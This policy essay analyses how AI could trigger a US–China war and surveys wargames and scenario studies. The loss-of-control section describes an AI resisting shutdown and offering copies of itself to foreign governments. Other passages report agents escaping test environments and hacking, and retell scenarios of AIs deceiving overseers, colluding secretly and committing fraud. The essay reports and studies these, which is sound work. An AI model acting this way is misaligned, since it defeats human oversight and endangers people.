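Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the two countries. China claims the island, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons but doesn't say whether it would fight to defend it. In 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan before a presidential election there, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. A new crisis could begin with a Chinese blockade, a step by Taiwan towards formal independence or a collision at sea.

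AI makes Taiwan more important, because factories there make most of the world's best chips. Suppose American computing power would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year. If a blockade stopped all new chips for that year, the United States would end it with 40 percent of the computing power it had expected. China would lose less, since American controls already keep it from buying most of these chips. The controls may therefore have removed one of Beijing's reasons not to disrupt the factories.

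A Chinese government that feared American AGI might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow its development. But the United States would keep the chips it already had, so a blockade would do little to stop a project that was nearly finished, and it would risk nuclear war. Fear about AI is more likely to make a government less willing to compromise during a crisis than to make it start one.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game about such a crisis. It begins in the summer of 2027, when Chinese exercises effectively quarantine Taiwan and American intelligence detects preparations for cyberattacks on US transport networks. Beijing hopes the attacks would delay American forces and put political pressure on the president. This path is dangerous because an attack on American railways or ports would bring the conflict to American territory before the two militaries had fought.

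Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, suggests supplementing military strength with specific political assurances between the two governments, tied to acts of restraint that each can verify. The American defence strategy of 2026 calls for a "decent peace" but also a strong military defence along the chain of islands off China's coast, and it does not mention Taiwan. Assurances about Taiwan would be hard to negotiate, but they would directly address the cause of the crisis, which an AI agreement could not.

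### Accidents that look like attacks

Washington and Beijing have often misread each other even when AI was not involved. In the 2010s, Swaine helped organise a crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The move alarmed the Chinese team because the carrier was now harder to attack and well placed to launch combat operations.

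Real accidents have caused similar suspicion. In 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed faulty targeting information, but Beijing did not accept the explanation. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Neither accident led to fighting, partly because both governments had time to talk.

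An AI agent that broke into foreign computers could leave the two powers less time to react. In a scenario from NonZero Newsletter, one of them mistakes a computer failure for the first wave of a cyberattack and strikes back in desperation. Agents have already got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that Reuters reported in December. Rendall and colleagues cite a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which METR investigated in August 2026.

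Brundage describes a faster version, a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010. In a flash war, automated systems on each side react to the other's moves and do serious damage before people understand what is happening. It is not clear how likely AI systems are to behave this way. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They say nobody yet knows what causes such systems to escalate.

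The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could slow this path. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that reduced secrecy and helped rivals communicate. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification, but governments often have their own reasons to send a warning.

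The US and China might make escalation less likely if each refused to let automated systems retaliate against a cyberattack, so that a person had time to decide whether to respond. Waiting would do little harm in most cases, because a government can usually disconnect the affected computers immediately. It would be more dangerous if the attack had disabled missile defences during a war.

### Losing control of an AI system

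An AI system that resisted attempts to shut it down would threaten both countries, but they might still disagree about what to do. Suppose an American company lost control of one and Washington kept quiet while engineers tried to contain it. If Beijing found out, it would have to decide whether to wait, help or attack the data centres. It might also suspect that Washington still controlled the system.

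The system could make this worse. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the system might send copies of itself to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might be tempted to accept. They also think humans and AI could come to fear each other as rival states do. People would want to shut the system down before it became too powerful, and the system would have a reason to act before they did.

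The evidence on how likely this is comes mostly from small incidents and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which does not mean they expected it to escape or defeat all attempts at control. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 show that AI can cross boundaries its developers have set, but none took over anything comparable to a government.

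Brundage points out that neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI, just as neither wants the other's nuclear weapons to be poorly guarded. Both countries therefore have reason to agree on minimum standards for human oversight and for protecting the most capable models from theft. But better protection would also hide each country's projects from the other, as Delaney warned.

### Domestic politics

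Elections and leadership changes make the commitment problem harder, because a successor can break even a president's sincere promise. The United States joined the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 and left it under a new president in 2018. Beijing therefore has reason to be wary of any promise that depends on decades of American restraint.

Leaders could feel pressure to look tough at several moments in the next two years. The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold a congress in 2027, Taiwan will elect a president in January 2028, and the United States will do so that November. A crisis would be harder to settle if either the Chinese or the American leader expected rivals at home to attack a compromise as weakness.

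Politics can also make competition an aim in itself. Swaine thinks Washington measures success largely by military deployments, alliances and trade restrictions, all of which give Beijing reason to respond in kind. He thinks China does the same. Companies add to the pressure when they cite the Chinese threat to argue against regulation or for public money. They may sincerely believe in the threat, but they also benefit when other people believe in it.

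A different danger arises because Beijing, as Lonergan notes, judges AI risks partly by whether they threaten the Communist Party's rule. It might see an AI tool that helped Chinese citizens get around censorship as an attack on the state, even if Washington thought the tool harmless.

Laws and treaties are stronger restraints than leaders' personal promises because they are harder for a successor to undo. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, which an agreement with China might not get. Regular contact between the two countries' technical staff doesn't require a Senate vote.

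### Third parties

A third country or a small group could start a crisis that neither Washington nor Beijing wanted. Fearon thinks this is a greater danger than AI-enabled conquest. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he warns that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or turn members of a society against one another.

A criminal attack on American hospitals with a modified Chinese open-weight model could break a stable rivalry. Investigators might identify the model quickly, but that would not show who had used it. During a confrontation over Taiwan, American officials might assume that Beijing was responsible. Someone who wanted the two countries to fight could choose a Chinese model so that officials would blame Beijing.

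Other governments could also change the course of the race. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few have enough compute to compete with the leaders now, but better methods reduce the amount they need. If the United States and China agreed to slow down, both would have to worry about the least careful of the other governments.

The main safeguard is the ability to establish who carried out an attack. Washington and Beijing could exchange technical evidence after a major incident, although each would have to trust that the other had not altered it. They could also agree in advance not to treat the country where a model was developed as evidence of the attacker's nationality.

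### What simulation games have found

Simulation games can reveal choices that planners overlook, though they can't show how likely a war is. The largest published set of game results about an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total.

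Players form four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. It can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and political, military and cyber strength. If a team builds the most advanced AI, a roll of the dice usually determines whether that AI is safe.

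In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Cyberattacks often decided the last stage, sometimes because one side stole the other's research. Taiwan came up often, but a blockade usually slowed American research without deciding the game. The facilitators found that a cyber build-up could be more destabilising than a military one, probably because players could do it in secret.

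Agreements rarely solved the problem. Players often began to negotiate only near the end of a game and ran out of time. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build advanced AI together, at least one team usually cheated. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the designers had grown more worried about governments using force when they fell behind.

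These findings have serious limits:

- The three facilitators whose memories supplied the results had also designed the game and helped to write the paper.
- They had filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games.
- Many players already worked on AI risks or were training to do so, and none of the in-person games took place in China.
- The rules reward teams for gaining power, which may encourage more aggression than real leaders would show.

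Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' views could have influenced the stories. The phrase "quite a few" also doesn't give a rate. The games are good evidence that informed people can see an attack on the leader as sensible, but they are a poor guide to how often a real government would order one.

RAND has run more exercises, and shorter ones, on a platform called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven reports 52 runs in about a year, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so runs averaged about 13 players. The players included policymakers, technologists and people from industry. RAND says it aims to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what will happen.

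*Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, which RAND ran four times, where players acting as senior American security officials advise the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players found they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could decide how to deal with other countries. Because every player represented Washington, the exercise could not show how Beijing would interpret the American response. Swaine's carrier simulation has fewer published details, but it included Chinese participants, so it is better evidence of how misunderstandings arise between the two countries.

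### Which dangers have the best evidence

The dangers below are ranked by how closely past events resemble them, starting with those that have the best evidence. The ranking does not measure how likely or destructive each one is.

| Danger | Closest evidence | What has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crisis over Taiwan | Real military crises, including that of 1996 | A crisis that began because of AI |
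| 2. Accident mistaken for an attack | The US–China incidents of 1999 and 2001, and AI agents that hacked outside systems | A military response to an AI accident |
| 3. Domestic politics | Governments that abandoned their predecessors' agreements | A change of leader that caused an AI crisis |
| 4. Sudden capability jump | Mythos Preview and the cryptographic findings | An attack meant to cancel out such a jump |
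| 5. Hidden models | Important discoveries by unreleased models | A confrontation over a suspected secret model |
| 6. Third parties | The Balkan crisis that led to war in 1914 | An AI attack that set the two powers against each other |
| 7. Loss of control | Small escapes from test environments | A system that nobody could shut down |

Loss of control could do the most damage, but it comes last because the known incidents are much smaller than the one people fear. The table omits preventive war because it is a possible response to several of these dangers. States have fought preventive wars, but no nuclear power has launched an all-out attack on another to stop it from growing stronger.

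The dangers can also make each other worse. Suppose an AI accident has a 1 percent chance of leading to retaliation in normal times and a 20 percent chance during a military crisis. If the two countries are in crisis a tenth of the time and accidents are equally likely at any time, almost 70 percent of the retaliation would come from accidents during crises. An alert channel that worked only when relations were calm would be unavailable for most of the accidents that lead to retaliation.

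## What published scenarios predict and how they have fared

A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold, usually written to help people prepare. It might include the claim that if Washington tightens its chip controls, Chinese models will fall further behind. A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 30 percent chance that China's best model will trail by more than a year at the end of 2028. Anyone can grade a person who makes many such forecasts by checking whether about 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance happened.

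Adding detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only an 11 percent chance of coming true. Checking which of its assumptions have held is therefore more useful than asking whether all of it happened.

### How a scenario study is built

Scenario writers usually choose the variables that drive events, fix a value for each, work out what would follow, and name signs that would show which path the world is taking. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, follows most of these steps.

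The Centre for Future Generations says it began with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped factors such as a blockade of Taiwan, which mattered mainly as causes of something else on the list, and factors such as job losses, which were mostly consequences. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question. The American lead counts as narrow, for example, if the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. A safety agreement counts only if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, accept binding limits on developing the most powerful models.

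Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, and the team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that no full arms race would occur unless AI could at least triple the speed of AI research, which rules out a quarter of the combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types and published five stories with two endings each.

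These ten endings do not each have a 10 percent chance. The team left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models spread without serious misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

The choice of variables also limits what a study can find. A study that assumes China is racing to the frontier can't show what would happen if it weren't. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman treat China's strategy as a variable. Beijing might be racing to the frontier, or it might be concentrating on adoption and releasing an occasional large model that keeps the Americans focused on the frontier. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose the future they think most likely, then test their plans against more dangerous ones.

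### Two scenarios from Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028 that differ mainly in American policy. In the first, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls, obstructs distillation and promotes exports of American AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. Chinese companies sell little outside a small group of autocracies, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gain in 2028.

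In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps in its export controls open or loosens the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China more than makes up for this by putting AI to use faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. They run on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it meets demand at home with American chips it has bought under licence, smuggled or rented.

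Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first scenario, and it describes only two of the four possible combinations of American policy and Chinese progress. It leaves out the possibility that China stays close despite tighter controls, and the possibility that China falls behind despite looser ones because American companies spend much more. These omissions make American policy look more decisive than anyone has shown it to be.

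The lower end of the predicted lead is plausible. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, the rate used in the earlier calculation of how far a follower trails, an 11-fold advantage amounts to a lead of about 14 months. A 24-month lead would require a 56-fold advantage, unless Chinese companies also lost access to American methods.

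### Four scenarios from OpenAI

*AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, looks two years ahead. It probably dates from around the end of 2025, because OpenAI's newsletter list, *The Prompt* (2025), places it just before a post on the first anniversary of DeepSeek's R1 model. The study has two drivers, compute and adoption, and four outcomes. DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI's Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race* describes how OpenAI's diagram arranges these outcomes.

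| | American AI leads in adoption | Chinese AI leads or gains in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **American compute grows strongly** | America's AI Century | China's AI+ World |
| **American compute growth slows** | The US Standard | Global AI with Chinese Characteristics |

In "America's AI Century", the United States solves its shortages of power and infrastructure and leads in models and use. In "The US Standard", construction slows in the United States, but foreign customers stay with American companies because of trust and alliances. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute, but more and more countries choose China for its prices, its willingness to adapt models and the scale at which it can install them. In the remaining scenario, China leads in chips, models and use because of looser export controls, technical breakthroughs and an American economic slowdown.

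Brannen suggests watching China's progress in compute, each side's market share abroad, and adoption within the two countries. These are sensible signs to watch in a contest over customers, which is how OpenAI, which sells AI and needs very large data centres, sees the competition. The study includes no scenario with a war, an agreement to hold back, or a serious accident.

A blogger who reposted *AI Global Scenario-Planning* with commentary from a Chinese perspective gave each scenario a probability: 40 percent for "China's AI+ World", 25 for "America's AI Century", 20 for "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" and 15 for "The US Standard". These add up to 100 percent, which leaves no chance of a war, a treaty or anything else that OpenAI omitted. In the future the blogger considers most likely, America leads in research and China in everyday use, which is close to Kahl's divided lead.

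### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which has no AI to sell, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story that aims for "predictive accuracy". The main driver of events is AI that does AI research. By 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using AI agents to make research progress ten times as fast as humans could alone. China puts most of its AI compute into one national project and steals one of OpenBrain's models, but it has too few chips to take the lead.

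The story splits into two endings when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest AI is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the Americans keep using it because China is close behind. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a sham peace, and the AI they design together kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans pool their compute, accept closer oversight and build an AI they can control. This AI makes a secret deal with the Chinese AI, which betrays its own government, and the Communist Party later loses power.

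One ending is a shared catastrophe and the other is American dominance. Neither involves a long rivalry, because AI improves so quickly in both that a short lead decides the outcome. The AI Futures Project accepts that slower progress would help China. If Washington keeps enforcing its chip rules poorly, the group expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 and China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. It thinks strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 or later.

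The two endings of *AI 2027* also differ as predictions. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that the second ending was an attempt to reach a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation". That ending shows what *AI 2027* considers possible, which may be quite far from what it considers likely.

In February, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in late 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029, still before the group expects China to make enough chips of its own. These grades mostly concern how fast AI is improving, so a good grade does not show that the scenario is right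 about Chinese policy.

### Scenarios from authors with nothing to sell

In "Arms race", one of five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the US and Chinese governments each start a secret project with their leading companies in 2026. China steals American models in 2027, and in early 2028 the United States retaliates with a cyberattack that cuts much of the power to the Chinese project. Chinese leaders fear that American AI will soon be able to disable their nuclear weapons. They propose a pause in military AI and link it to Taiwan, but the United States refuses because it could not verify a pause.

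In one ending, China invades Taiwan, and automated forces escalate the war until each side attacks the other's data centres. In the other, a Chinese blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then a truce, which is a form of managed rivalry. Under the truce, both countries pause some military AI programmes, China guarantees mineral supplies, and foreign auditors monitor the data centres. Each country repeatedly accuses the other of cheating, but neither is willing to go to war over evidence it can't verify.

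"Diplomacy" begins in 2027, when an American AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000 through fraud and theft. The sum is small, but the escape frightens governments. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more powerful models to the public, though both continue to develop them internally. If researchers learn how to control these models before the temptation to use them becomes too strong, a treaty with licences and inspections follows. Otherwise, an American president allows a limited trial of the restricted models in 2031, and China does the same within days.

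*China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) summarises a calmer Chinese forecast, from a book by the Tsinghua University scholar about the next decade. He looks mainly at the two countries' relative power and how far other governments trust them. He expects the military gap to narrow, which would intensify the arms race but also make both sides more careful to avoid war. By 2035 they may have agreed on rules for AI and AGI, which they would then ask other countries to accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear non-proliferation.

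Yan has no commercial stake, but Beijing would welcome his expectation that other countries will trust China more than the United States. He considers who might govern the United States after Trump but not who might govern China, and his summary does not mention Taiwan. He reviewed his earlier predictions, which ran to 2023, and found 82.3 percent of them accurate. That figure means little without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. For example, a prediction each year that the two countries would not go to war would have been right every time so far. In many of his new predictions, he says only that something "may" happen, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

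Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also expects rivalry without simple confrontation. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”？*, Cai calls this "symbiotic competition" and attributes it to linked industries, shared dangers and contacts between researchers. The industrial links may weaken as the two countries reduce their dependence on each other.

### The record to December 2026

| Assumption | Who made it | What had happened by December 2026 |
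|---|---|---|
| China trails by three to six months through 2028 | AI Futures Project | Estimates ranged from under two months to about ten |
| China combines its main AI efforts from 2026 | AI Futures Project | Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai still had separate models |
| Chinese laboratories are moving away from open-weight releases | Anthropic | Moonshot published the weights of its best model in November |
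| Tighter chip controls, in the first scenario | Anthropic | Washington approved many H200 sales, then restricted rented compute |
| The United States keeps adding compute, in two scenarios | *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | It gained 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026 |
| An escaped AI agent leads to a hotline by 2029 | Centre for Future Generations | Agents had escaped from tests, and the governments had agreed on an incident channel |
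| Rules on AI between the two governments by 2035 | Yan | Talks and a channel, but no limits on development |

American computing capacity has grown strongly, as it does in two of OpenAI's scenarios. It is not yet clear which of the two is closer to events, because the evidence on adoption is mixed. Adoption is hard to judge partly because OpenAI's adoption axis does not separate American use of AI from China's share of the market for models. When an American company such as Airbnb runs a Chinese model on American servers, it adds to both.

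The narrow gap and the spread of cheap Chinese models look more like Anthropic's second scenario than its first. American policy moved towards the first scenario only in November, so the gap in late 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. If Washington enforces the new rule well and China still trails by about three months, Anthropic's account of what holds China back will look weak.

The first scenario also requires a sharp change in the two countries' relative speed. Suppose China was three months behind in early December 2026. To trail by 12 months at the end of 2028, it would have to make only 16 months' worth of American progress in 25 months, about two-thirds of the American pace. To trail by 24 months, it would have to make only four months' worth, about one-sixth of that pace. If the gap is already nine months, as some estimates suggest, a 12-month gap is much easier to reach.

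The AI Futures Project's estimate of the gap between the US and China has held up well. The project also predicted that China would concentrate its compute, but there is no public evidence that this has happened. China could be doing it secretly, although it would be hard to hide the transfer of most of its AI chips.

Diplomacy has gone further than most of these scenarios predicted. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel without a disaster like the one in "Diplomacy" happening first. Yan's forecast fits this best, partly because it predicts very little for this early period.

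This is weak evidence about how the competition will end. Anthropic's scenarios were less than seven months old in early December, and Yan's had more than nine years to run. Different futures can also begin in much the same way. Suppose war and lasting rivalry seemed equally likely at the start of 2026, and a year like 2026 had a 50 percent chance of happening if war was coming and a 60 percent chance if lasting rivalry was. Seeing such a year would then raise the chance of lasting rivalry only from 50 to about 55 percent.

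### Expert forecasts

Published probabilities are much rarer than scenarios. The nearest thing to a large expert forecast is Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of members of the Council on Foreign Relations and its partner institutes. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The questions were about 2035, and respondents answered the two main ones on a slider from 0 to 100.

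Respondents used a slider to predict how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, from 0 ("highly concentrated", with two to three actors) to 100 (dozens). Forty-six percent expected concentration and 54 percent expected a wider spread. Most had strong opinions, and only 10 percent chose a number between 40 and 60. The small majority for a wider spread came from the oldest group. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with about 57 percent of those between 35 and 64.

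The other slider ran from common rules that all major countries follow and enforce to a separate set of rules in each. Brandt and Segal report the results so that a higher number means closer to common rules. The average was 32, which is a position on the scale, not a 32 percent chance of common rules. More than 80 percent of respondents answered below 50, so the typical respondent expects the world to be nearer to separate rules than to common ones.

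Asked what might change these expectations, more than 70 percent of respondents thought a serious AI accident or a binding treaty would bring rules closer together. Fifty-three percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would drive them apart, and the same share thought it would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. Respondents most often chose a deal between Washington and Beijing as the way a binding agreement among many countries might begin. They also thought that military AI made war between great powers more likely, which is in some tension with Yan's forecast.

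These answers give little indication of which country will lead, because two or three actors could all be American companies or could include one from China. The survey had no questions about the gap between the countries' best models or the probability of a treaty or a war. Its respondents were also geographically concentrated. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America and 3 percent were in East Asia and the Pacific.

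Better questions would have dates and clear conditions, and the Centre for Future Generations has already written some of them. A forecaster could ask whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, will accept binding limits on powerful models by the end of 2030. Asking the same people this every six months would show whether events such as the Shenzhen summit changed their minds.

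### Where the stories stop

OpenAI's scenarios end around 2027, Anthropic's in 2028, *AI 2027* in 2030, and the stories from Brussels by 2032. All of these scenarios describe how the two countries might get through a period of rapid change, but the situation in a scenario's last year may not last, and "America's AI Century," for example, could end within 18 months.

Anthropic accepts that the competition has no end point, so even in its first scenario the United States would still have to defend its lead from 2029 on. That could become much harder in the 2030s, when the AI Futures Project expects China to make more of its own chips. If the American lead depended on chip controls, it might peak just as Anthropic's scenario ends.

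*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, divides the competition into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one comes close, one has it alone, and finally both have it. CNAS, like Fearon, doubts that having AGI would automatically bring dominance. It also recommends that Washington prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. If Beijing prepares to do the same, the phase in which only one country has AGI could be short, and the last phase would matter most in the long run.

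Few authors have described that last phase in detail. *AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a proposal for what governments should do, not a forecast, and the project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the Brussels story of a truce after the Taiwan blockade, peace depends on replacing the world's AI chips with new ones that can record and restrict all training. This requires two more years without a war, and the story ends before they have passed.
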